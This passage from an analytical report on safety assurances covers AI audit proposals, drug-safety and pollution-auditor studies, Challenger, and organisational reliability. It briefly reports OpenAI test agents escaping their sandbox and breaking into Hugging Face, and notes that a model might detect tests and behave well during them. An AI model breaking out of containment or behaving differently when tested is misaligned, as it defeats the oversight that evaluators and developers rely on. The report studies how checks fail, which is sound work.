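Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for advanced AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and say the third and fourth are not yet feasible. The levels are useful for stopping a company from presenting a brief review as a full inspection. Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change. Under such a rule, OpenAI's confidence in its sandbox would have lapsed in May.

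METR's inquiry fell short of the proposed audits, despite its unusually good access to transcripts. The proposal would let auditors adjust an audit's scope as problems emerge and examine how the company makes safety decisions. METR could do neither freely, and it could not assess the decisions to let the tests continue in June and resume in July. Several of the proposal's authors, including some from METR, work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and might gain work from it. Another author is Steven Adler, the former OpenAI employee who asked the company for regular reports on distressed users.

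Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* that developers' evaluations of themselves cannot ensure safety, because companies want to launch, use testers who resemble one another, and test before release although risks keep changing afterwards. These are real weaknesses, but OpenAI's Critical rating shows that internal evaluation can still reach the right answer. Its usefulness depends on what the company is trying to establish.

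In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants mandatory risk assessments and outside testing for the leading laboratories, with evaluators working inside the companies. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had backed his earlier call for a slowdown in September.

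Axios reported in December, in *AI leaders beg*, that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the industry they are supposed to restrain. Established companies can afford lawyers, security staff and months of testing more easily than new competitors can, and Amodei runs one that would benefit if fewer rivals reached the frontier. His support is therefore not good evidence that the plan would serve the public.

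His interest does not make the plan wrong either. Lawmakers could limit the burden on small companies by applying the plan only to developers of the most capable models, and they could assign the tests to bodies that the industry does not control. Outside testing before release would probably have missed the July break-in, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the hacking. Evaluators inside the company might have seen the alert on 27 June and asked why the test was still running, but only if they had access to security alerts and the authority to report what they found. If OpenAI could choose their questions and edit their report, they would be in much the same position as METR was in August.

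## Studies across many firms on how self-assessment fails and what improves it

Individual cases cannot show how often assurances fail. To find a rate, researchers have to record what happened to every product or company in a whole group. They have done this for new drugs, clinical trials, polluting factories and product recalls. They did not count false assurances directly, but in each study they counted something related, such as new warnings on drugs or false pollution readings.

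### How often approved drugs run into trouble

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent kind) and safety communications (public notices about a risk). By February 2017, after a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of the drugs (32%) had at least one of these events. The first typically came about four years after approval.

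Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals. About a third of new drugs turned out to have a risk that the FDA thought worth announcing, but just over 1% proved unsafe enough to be withdrawn.

The rate depends on what counts as a problem. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* examined 52 cancer drugs that the FDA had let onto the market early, on preliminary evidence of benefit, between 2011 and 2020. Of these, 36 (69%) later had a safety action, compared with 32% in the study by Downing and colleagues. But the 69% includes drugs that only received ordinary new warnings on the label, which Downing and colleagues didn't count. Without those warnings, at most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%) had a safety action. An older estimate that counted only boxed warnings and withdrawals, cited in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, was lower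 still, at a 20% chance of either over 25 years.

An assurance can be justified even if a problem appears later. Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. If a drug causes a serious reaction in one patient in 5,000, a trial that gives it to 1,000 people has an 82% chance of producing no cases (0.9998^1,000). If a million people then take the drug, about 200 will have the reaction, and the FDA will probably add a warning. A company that had said the rate was probably below 1 in 333, which the rule of three allows, would still be right, but one that had said the drug did not cause the reaction would have claimed more than its trial could show. Downing's count would not distinguish between the two. Downing, quoted in Pharmacy Times' *Drug safety concerns often noted after receiving FDA approval*,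 described the gap as "residual uncertainty" about new drugs.

Some kinds of drugs had more safety events than others. The rate was 3.8 times as high for psychiatric drugs, 2.2 times for drugs with accelerated approval, and 1.9 times for drugs that the FDA approved close to its own deadline. Drugs it reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate. Deadline pressure may have led reviewers to miss problems, but difficult applications also take longer to review and are more likely to be approved near a deadline. The study cannot separate these explanations. It also counts a safety problem only if the FDA noticed it and acted on it, so a harmful drug that nobody studied after approval would count as a success.

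Many assurances about drugs hold up. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* reviewed 24 studies that South Korea required after approving the drugs. In the 22 that measured effectiveness, no result differed significantly from the earlier trials, and the safety findings mostly matched what doctors already knew. The safety evidence is weaker than it sounds because none of the studies had a comparison group. In one, 3.1% of patients had suspected reactions not listed on the drug's label, but the overall conclusion was still "no significant new information".

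### Who funds the evidence

Companies pay for much of the research behind their assurances. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) examined whether this funding affects the findings. The review, published by Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways.

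| How often company-funded studies had | Ratio to other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 | Very low |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 | Low |

If 60% of independently funded studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that 76% of company-funded studies did.

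Lundh and colleagues describe the results on harms as similar, but the evidence is too thin to support that. It is consistent with company-funded studies being anywhere from a third less likely to almost three times as likely as others to report reassuring results on harms. An earlier version of the review looked more decisive, and *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* cites it as showing that company-funded studies were less likely to find harms. The updated review leaves that uncertain, and it is the question that matters most for a safety assurance.

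In company-funded studies, the conclusions agreed with the results less often than in other studies (ratio 0.83, from six papers). Some researchers evidently concluded more than their data supported. This finding is also relevant to assurances, because people make those after seeing the data too.

Company-funded studies did as well as others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment), so sloppy methods do not explain the difference. The checks may miss earlier decisions, such as which patients to enrol or which drug to use as the comparator. Merck's scientists, for example, considered leaving people with heart disease out of a Vioxx trial.

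The review's main weakness is that companies choose what to study. If they mostly pay for large trials of products that already look promising, their trials should succeed more often even without any bias. Company-funded trials can still provide good evidence. Pfizer, for example, paid for PRECISION, the best evidence on Celebrex.

More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by companies and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Both figures are probably higher than they would be for trials in general, because successful trials attract more citations.

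*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found the opposite in animal research. It combined 49 experiments on statins, which lower cholesterol, and the estimated benefit was nearly three times as large in experiments without company funding. Only three experiments had company funding alone and another 12 had mixed funding, so the comparison is uncertain. One plausible explanation is that companies use animal experiments to decide whether to pay for human trials, and flattering results could lead them into an expensive failure. Later trials, by contrast, also have to persuade regulators and doctors. If this explanation is right, a company's evidence is more trustworthy when the company would lose money by believing a false result.

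### Who pays the checker

Hiring an outside auditor does not solve the problem if the auditor depends on the company for work. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required certain polluting factories to get a yearly audit. Each factory chooses and pays a private firm to measure its pollution and report to the state's pollution board. Factories that kept this arrangement during the experiment described below reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average. An audit of a typical textile plant should have cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

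Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the pollution board to test a different arrangement. They took 473 factories, most of them textile plants, and randomly put about half under new rules for two years. The new rules changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, so the factory could not look for a lenient one.
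- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. This was enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

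The researchers also had the colleges check a sample of factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% were over it. The auditors had also put 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range. Presumably, a factory that barely complied was less likely to attract attention than one that reported very low pollution.

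The results for all pollutants together show how much an audit was worth under each set of rules:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings over the limit that auditors passed | 65% | 14% |
| Chance that a reading the auditor passed was really within the limit | 66% | 92% |

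The last two rows follow from the first two, assuming auditors never failed a reading that was within the limit. A pass raised the chance that a reading was within the limit by only ten percentage points under the old rules, from 56% to 66%, but by 30 points under the new ones. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29% of all readings to 5%.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules, so the new rules had not simply replaced worse auditors with better ones. Whether a firm audited honestly apparently depended on who was paying and who might check.

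The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules, mainly because they released less water pollution. But the share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could have been chance. The improvement came mostly from very dirty factories, which could cut their pollution a lot and still be over the limit. They had reason to cut it because the pollution board reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. Part of the difference in averages came from a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules, and when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the high readings were real, since those factories had long records of violations.

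The experiment cannot show which of the four changes produced the effect, because every factory under the new rules got all four and there were too few factories to test each one separately. The changes also depended on one another. A flat fee would not stop a factory from choosing a lenient auditor, and random assignment would not help if the fee was too low to pay for measurements. Without repeat readings, a factory could bribe its assigned auditor.

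Duflo and colleagues found some clues about the reforms' separate effects. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. Auditors also seemed to report more accurately at factories under the old rules after the colleges had recently checked their work. But the researchers did not assign either change at random, so other causes are possible. A regulator that copied only the cheapest of the reforms could not count on the same result. Duflo and colleagues also warn that their findings may not apply to other industries or countries.

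### When companies keep voluntary promises

The US chemical industry began policing itself in 1989 through a programme called Responsible Care, after a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. Members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association had to adopt codes containing more than 100 management practices, but the codes did not say how far a company had to cut its pollution. Members assessed their own progress, no outsider had to verify it, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

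King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, examined whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used yearly reports from 1987 to 1996 that 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, made to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production.

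Companies with dirtier facilities were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly, on average, than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, but members improved no faster after the programme began than before it. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may even have done more to improve non-members, by drawing public attention to them.

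The finding that members did worse is uncertain. In a second analysis, King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time to remove the effect of lasting differences between companies. Members still appeared to improve more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. That analysis had little data on the programme's effect, because only companies that joined or left after 1990 could provide it. The emissions figures also came from the facilities' own reports, and members may have reported more carefully than non-members. The study is therefore stronger evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' progress than that it slowed them down. It also provides little evidence about goals other than emissions, such as preventing accidents.

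The industry later tightened Responsible Care. It told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, an article from King's business school, the Tuck School of Business, says a federal report credited King and Lenox's research with helping to improve Responsible Care.

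King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with nuclear power, where the researcher Joseph Rees judged that self-regulation had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The nuclear industry's association had fewer members, which faced less competition, and the federal regulator could act if a member ignored the association. Twice the association passed its assessment to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

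In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied individual companies' promises rather than an industry programme. Their sample was US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, some of which had committed to finding and reporting their own violations. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were less likely to if they had committed under an explicit threat of penalties or had a poor record of obeying the law.

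The result about threats may be compatible with King and Lenox's view that self-regulation needs sanctions. A company that promises to self-regulate to escape a penalty may lose interest once the threat has passed, whereas regular inspections continue. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement. Their study's main weakness is that companies chose whether to make the commitment, and regulators probably threatened the companies they already distrusted. Part of the difference may therefore come from the kind of company involved.

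The finding about poor records fits the same researchers' earlier work. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) examined whether companies that report their own violations also police themselves well. According to *The Benefit of Self-Regulation Policies* in strategy+business, self-reporting companies with good records were more likely to do so than those with a history of violations. Self-regulation seems to work least well for the companies that most need to improve.

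An outside certificate does not guarantee that a company keeps its promises. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied companies in China that held certificates from ISO, the international standards body. Companies with the same certificate could follow the standard more or less closely, depending partly on whether their customers monitored them and whether they expected customers to punish violations.

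### Stock options and product recalls

How a company pays its chief executive may also affect safety. A stock option is a right to buy shares later at a fixed price. An executive with options can make a great deal of money if the share price rises, but can let them lapse and lose nothing if it falls. Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015) asked whether options encourage chief executives to favour speed over thoroughness.

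*Throwing caution to the wind* followed 386 chief executives of FDA-regulated companies from 2004 to 2011 (described in Gilroy, 2015). The companies sold food, drinks and medical devices (NC State ERM Initiative, *Throwing Caution to the Wind*). Chief executives who received more of their pay in stock options over two years were more likely to have a product recall in the following year. The link was weaker for long-serving chief executives and almost absent for founders, possibly because founders care more about protecting the company they built.

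The size of the effect is less clear. According to a press report quoted in Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016), raising options from 25% to 75% of pay "raises the probability of a subsequent product recall by 35%". If the risk was originally 10%, this most likely means it rose to 13.5%, but a reader could take it to mean a rise to 45%.

The study does not show that options cause recalls. Boards may give more options at companies that are growing quickly or launching many new products, and such companies could have more recalls however they paid their leaders. A recall is also an ambiguous sign of safety, because it means that a product had a fault but also that somebody found it and acted on it. Toyota kept its recalls down for a while by hiding sticking pedals. A company that pays its chief executive mostly in options could therefore have more recalls because it is careless or fewer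 because it conceals problems, and the study would not detect the concealment.

### What applies to software and AI companies

Of these studies, only the Gujarat experiment assigned companies to different conditions at random, so it is the best evidence of cause and effect. It shows that private auditors can report honestly when their income does not depend on pleasing the company and somebody may repeat their measurements. The research on chemical companies, air pollution and ISO certificates is weaker, but it also suggests that companies keep their promises better when outsiders monitor them. The evidence on executive pay is strong enough to make large option grants suspect, but not to give much confidence about their effect. It may also apply poorly to the leading AI companies, since founders run both OpenAI and Anthropic.

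These studies do not measure how often AI companies' assurances fail. Downing's 32% describes drugs that a regulator had reviewed before sale and that stayed chemically the same afterwards, but an AI company can replace its model every few months. Downing and colleagues could include the drugs that caused no trouble because the FDA keeps records of both approvals and later warnings. A comparable count for AI would need a complete list of the assurances that companies gave at launch and a record of what went wrong later.

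Repeat testing could work well for AI. The engineering colleges in Gujarat had to measure different smoke than the auditor had, but a second evaluator can run the same test on the exact same version of a model. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, one of the evaluators has made a mistake or misreported the result. Random rechecks would be a useful addition to proposals for AI audits. They would not catch a flaw in the test itself, for example if the model can detect the test and behaves well in both runs. They would also work better on questions with clear answers, such as whether a model broke into a network, than on questions that experts disagree about, such as how to answer a person in distress.

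Assigning auditors at random would be harder for AI companies than it was for factories in Gujarat. Between 34 and 42 certified firms took part in each year of the experiment there, and any of them could measure a textile plant's pollution. Far fewer organisations can test the most advanced AI models, and they need the companies to give them inside access. The pollution board also had power over small factories, and had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them in the year before the experiment. An honest report on an AI company will have less effect if no regulator can act on it.

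Like nuclear operators, the leading AI companies are few enough to watch one another, and they share a reputation, since an accident at one could bring restrictions on all of them. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that a shared reputation tempts companies to leave the costly work to others. But AI companies compete much harder than nuclear operators did, and most countries have no regulator with powers like those of nuclear regulators to enforce their promises. Without outside checks, their voluntary commitments will probably work more like Responsible Care than like the nuclear programme.

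Ordinary software is an easier place to start. Many hospitals use the same prediction tools and have the records needed to test them, as they did with Epic's sepsis alarm. A group of hospitals could pay evaluators from a common fund, assign them to tools at random, and have a second team repeat some of the tests. If the group introduced these evaluators and the repeat tests separately, it could also learn which makes the reports more accurate.

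## Organizational conditions that separate sound confidence from overconfidence

Outside checks can make companies report more honestly, but they do not explain why capable people inside an organization come to believe a false assurance. Sociologists and engineers have debated this question for forty years, often when discussing the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

### The Challenger launch

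The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings were meant to stop hot gas from escaping through the joints of its two solid-fuel booster rockets. One joint leaked, and flame reached the main fuel tank.

NASA had known for years that gas was eroding the O-rings in the shuttle's boosters. The evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F (12°C). NASA's managers objected, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and the shuttle took off at 36°F (2°C), according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, said that NASA had reversed the usual burden of proof by making the engineers prove that the launch was unsafe, when normally somebody had to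 show that it was safe. His colleague Allan McDonald refused to sign the approval, so his boss signed it (Vice's *How Challenger Exploded, and Other Mistakes Were Made*).

In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) describes how she changed her mind about the Challenger disaster after examining NASA's own records. She had chosen it as an example of organizational misconduct, believing, like many readers of the presidential commission's report, that managers had broken rules and knowingly gambled with lives to stay on schedule. She found that the three most controversial alleged violations had all followed NASA's rules. In 1985, for example, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters and then waived it before every flight. At NASA, a waiver was a signed document recording an extra review, but the commission took "waive" to mean "ignore".

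Vaughan found that on flight after flight, engineers discovered O-ring damage, treated it as a possible danger, analysed it and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. The next safe flight became a precedent for accepting more damage. She called this the normalization of deviance. The engineers who opposed Challenger's final launch had written many of the earlier assessments.

Production pressure helps explain why they continued. Politicians had cut the shuttle's budget and judged the shuttle by its efficiency, so managers and engineers came to see compromises between safety, cost and schedule as a normal part of their work. One manager told Vaughan that he spent far more time on the boosters' parachutes than on the O-rings, because a booster sank if its parachute failed, which cost money, whereas "we were just eroding O-rings".

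Information also got lost between departments, a problem Vaughan calls structural secrecy. At the lowest level, engineers argued all day over thick packages of charts. By the top level, the review had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes. Outside safety regulators rarely inspected and depended on NASA's engineers to tell them which problems were serious.

If Vaughan is right, punishing the managers would not have prevented another accident, because their replacements would have followed the same rules. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 supports her view. Foam had struck earlier shuttles without destroying them, and NASA had come to accept it, but this time it broke open a wing. The investigating board found similar organizational causes, but Vaughan largely wrote the relevant chapter of its report, so its finding is weaker confirmation than an independent one would be (*Critical Issues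 in the History of Spaceflight* (2006)).

Vaughan's account explains why NASA accepted O-ring erosion for years better than it explains the night before the launch, when engineers objected openly. Following a rule also does not make a decision reasonable. Jones points out in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that NASA's rules may have been inadequate.

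### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, and he asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle and its crew. He wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers said roughly 1 in 100 and managers said 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

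Engineers did not all agree, however. For the shuttle's main engines alone, NASA's managers again put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000, and engineers at its Marshall centre put it at 1 in 300. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, said 1 in 10,000, so the builder's engineers thought failure over thirty times less likely than the customer's engineers did. An independent consultant guessed 1 or 2 in 100.

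Feynman compared the O-ring decisions to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little evidence that the next will be safe. Vaughan objects that NASA's engineers had analysed the damage and believed that flying was safe. But Feynman explained why the analysis could not support that belief. Erosion had gone a third of the way to the depth at which an O-ring failed in a test, and NASA called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that if a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all. He wrote that officials had "fooled themselves", which is close to Vaughan's explanation of how people came to hold the belief sincerely.

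NASA had better evidence. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought careful selection and inspection might get the rate below 1 in 100. Jones describes a study for NASA that found a failure rate of about 1 in 40 for such boosters. The agency then used "engineering judgment" to assume a rate of 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. Jones traces this habit to the Apollo programme, when an analysis gave the Moon landings less than a 5% chance of success. NASA's administrator feared the number would do "irreparable harm" and ended such analyses, and Apollo's success then seemed to prove him right.

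The shuttle's record could not justify the managers' figure either. By the rule of three, 24 flights without a loss rule out only a risk above about 1 in 8 per flight.

Later estimates show how far off the early ones were:

| Estimate | Risk of losing the crew per flight |
|---|---|
| J. H. Wiggins Co., 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| R. K. Weatherwax, 1983 | 1 in 35 |
| NASA analysis, 1995 | 1 in 131 |
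| NASA analysis, 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| NASA's retrospective estimate for the first flight | 1 in 12 |

These figures come from *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett). *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) quotes a newspaper account of NASA's retrospective study with slightly higher numbers: 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for the next sixteen, including Challenger's last, and 1 in 90 by 2011. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights and fell substantially only after accidents had revealed its main causes.

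The retrospective figures may be somewhat too high. If they are right, the shuttle had only about a 7% chance of completing its first 24 flights safely. NASA lost two shuttles in the programme's 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The figures also rely on hindsight. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that a detailed analysis just before Challenger's last flight would have found only about a fifth of the true risk. John Shannon, who managed the shuttle programme, said there had been "no way to know at the time". That is a fair defence of an estimate of 1 in 50, but not of 1 in 100,000, which was far more optimistic than the engineers' figure, Weatherwax's figure and the record of earlier rockets.

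### How people learn from narrow escapes

In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested whether people take near misses as proof of safety. In one, participants who included NASA staff judged a fictional manager of an unmanned spacecraft mission. Everyone read about the same decisions, but different groups read different endings. Those told that the mission had escaped failure by luck rated the manager almost as highly as those told it had simply succeeded, and much more highly than those told it had failed.

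In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover when a dust storm was likely. They were told that driving through a storm carried a 40% risk of wheel failure. About three-quarters of those who knew that the rover had survived earlier storms chose to drive, compared with 13% of the rest. Both groups accepted the 40% figure, but past luck had made the first group more comfortable with that risk.

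A long run of safe outcomes is limited evidence of safety. If the shuttle had a 1 in 20 chance of disaster on each flight, it would still have had a 29% chance of completing 24 flights safely. The experiments also used imaginary missions, and NASA's managers had far more at stake than the volunteers.

In later work with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that the precautions people take after a near miss depend on how it is described. People who read that the defences had held took fewer precautions than people who had heard of no near miss, while those who read that only luck had prevented a disaster took about as many. A company that reports near misses to its staff should therefore say how close each one came to causing harm, but even that may only prevent complacency without making anyone more careful.

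### Can good organization prevent disasters?

In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley looked for organizations that ran dangerous technology with very few accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, where young crews launch and land jets on a crowded, moving deck. Almost the entire crew turns over about every forty months. The researchers credit constant training and a willingness to set rank aside when events move quickly. Even the lowest-ranking person on the deck must halt flights if they see a danger. Superiors don't punish false alarms, and they often praise correct ones in public.

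These habits take time to build. One aircraft carrier lost two weeks of preparation to cost-cutting, so its crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise. The crew succeeded, but Rochlin and colleagues saw that the risks were higher.

Karl Weick and others developed such observations into high-reliability theory. They argued that reliable organizations keep looking for failures, distrust simple explanations, and let the people who know most about a problem decide how to handle it.

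Charles Perrow had reached a more pessimistic conclusion after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody foresaw. In a tightly coupled one, trouble spreads before anyone can understand and stop it. Adding backups can make matters worse, because they add complexity and encourage people to take risks. Managers were more willing to launch Challenger because each joint in its boosters had a second O-ring, but the failure of the first ring led to the failure of the second.

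Supporters of high-reliability theory replied that aircraft carriers and air traffic control fit Perrow's description and still have few accidents. Perrow answered that good practice may prevent ordinary accidents but cannot eliminate those that arise from the system itself, which are the ones his theory is about.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, fault both Perrow and his opponents. A plane crash seems to support Perrow, and a long decline in crashes seems to support his opponents. Perrow also put whole industries into categories that fit their accident records badly. He ranked nuclear weapons and airliners among the riskiest systems, although they rarely have accidents, and mining relatively low, despite its bad record. He admitted that he might have inferred how complex some systems were from how often they failed,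 which would make his argument circular.

The high-reliability researchers may have credited organizations for safety that came from good engineering. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers made it loosely coupled, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. The researchers also studied aircraft carriers in peacetime, when crews could delay or divert planes. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the original studies covered parts of larger organizations, which may not represent the whole. Accident totals don't settle whether organization or engineering made carriers safer. The US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015 (Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*), but those numbers don't account for hours flown, and carriers gained angled decks and better landing aids after the 1940s.

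Perrow's theory is a poor excuse for most of the failed assurances examined here. NASA had years to respond to O-ring damage, and OpenAI had about six weeks of warnings before its agents entered Hugging Face, so in neither case did trouble spread too fast for anyone to intervene. Perrow's point about design is more useful. Jones argues that the shuttle was dangerous mainly because its crew sat beside the fuel tank and boosters with no means of escape, which better meetings could not have changed. The Therac-20's hardware interlocks protected patients from software faults that nobody had noticed.

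### Why a low error count can be a bad sign

In the 1990s Amy Edmondson studied medication errors in eight units at two hospitals. Units with better leadership and teamwork had higher rates of detected errors, though she had expected them to make fewer errors. A research assistant who did not know the results then observed the units and interviewed their staff. In some units people discussed mistakes openly, while in others they feared blame and kept quiet. The more open units generally had more recorded errors.

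Edmondson concluded that the better-led units were probably more willing to report errors. For example, a unit that makes 20 errors and records 80% of them has a count of 16. A worse unit that makes 40 errors and records 25% of them has a count of 10, so it looks safer.

The study covered only eight units and had no way to count the errors that everyone missed, so it cannot show that the better-led units actually made fewer. A high count may also simply mean that a unit makes many errors. But the study is a strong reason to ask how a company finds its problems before taking comfort in how few it reports. AECL could tell a hospital that it knew of no other incidents partly because it had no mechanism for following them up.

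### Sixteen assurances and six conditions

These explanations suggest six conditions that might separate sound confidence from overconfidence. The table rates the main cases on each condition at the time the company or agency relied on the assurance. The ratings are judgements, and a question mark means the public record does not show the answer. "Dissent" includes objections from outsiders.

| Assurance | Claim could be shown false | Tests could reveal the harm | Feedback quick and direct | Testers could stop it | Outsiders could see the data | Dissent reached deciders | Outcome |
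|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AECL: Therac-25 repair | No | No | No | ? | No | Yes | Failed |
| NASA: O-ring damage acceptable | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Failed |
| Merck: Vioxx safe for the heart | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Failed |
| Pfizer: Celebrex at about 200 mg no worse than older drugs | Yes | Yes | No | ? | Yes | ? | Held |
| Toyota: recall fixed the root cause | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | Failed |
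| Toyota: throttle electronics sound | Partly | Partly | No | ? | Partly | ? | Unresolved |
| Uber: operators will take over | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | ? | Failed |
| Tesla: Autopilot safer than ordinary driving | Partly | No | Partly | ? | No | ? | Unsupported |
| Waymo: fewer injury crashes | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | ? | Held so far |
| Waymo: school bus fault fixed | Yes | Partly | Partly | ? | Partly | Yes | Failed |
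| Meta: platforms safe for teenagers | Partly | No | No | ? | No | Yes | Failed |
| Epic: first sepsis alarm accurate | Yes | No | No | ? | Partly | ? | Failed |
| Epic: second sepsis alarm accurate | Yes | Yes | Partly | ? | Yes | ? | Held |
| OpenAI: April 2025 update fit to release | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Failed |
| OpenAI: mental health risks mitigated | No | Partly | No | ? | No | ? | Unresolved |
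| OpenAI: test agents isolated | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | Failed |

The three assurances that held were specific enough to be shown false, rested on tests that could have revealed a problem, and gave outsiders access to the data. None of the other thirteen met all three conditions. Waymo, Epic and OpenAI each made more than one of the assurances, and Waymo and Epic each had at least one that held and one that failed. A company's record on one claim is therefore a weak guide to its next, which may rest on different evidence.

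Confidence is sounder when it rests on a claim that could be shown false. The PRECISION trial's investigators fixed a limit for Celebrex's heart risk before they saw the results, so they could not change what counted as a pass. NASA changed its standard for shuttle engine turbine blades after problems appeared. Feynman describes a rule that blades could run for only half as long as test blades had survived. After cracks appeared, NASA let blades run for as long as the earliest cracked ones had lasted, and stopped treating a crack as a failure. AECL went further and used its calculated improvement to dismiss a later injury that should have counted as evidence against that improvement. A testable claim can still be wrong, however. Toyota's claim to have fixed the root cause was clear enough to test, but Toyota already held evidence against it.

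**Tests that could have revealed the harm.** Epic's two sepsis alarms come closest to a controlled comparison, because the same company made both for the same purpose. Only the second still worked without clues from doctors who already suspected sepsis. But a good test only helps if people act on the result. Toyota's own tests found the floor mat danger, and the company kept quiet about it.

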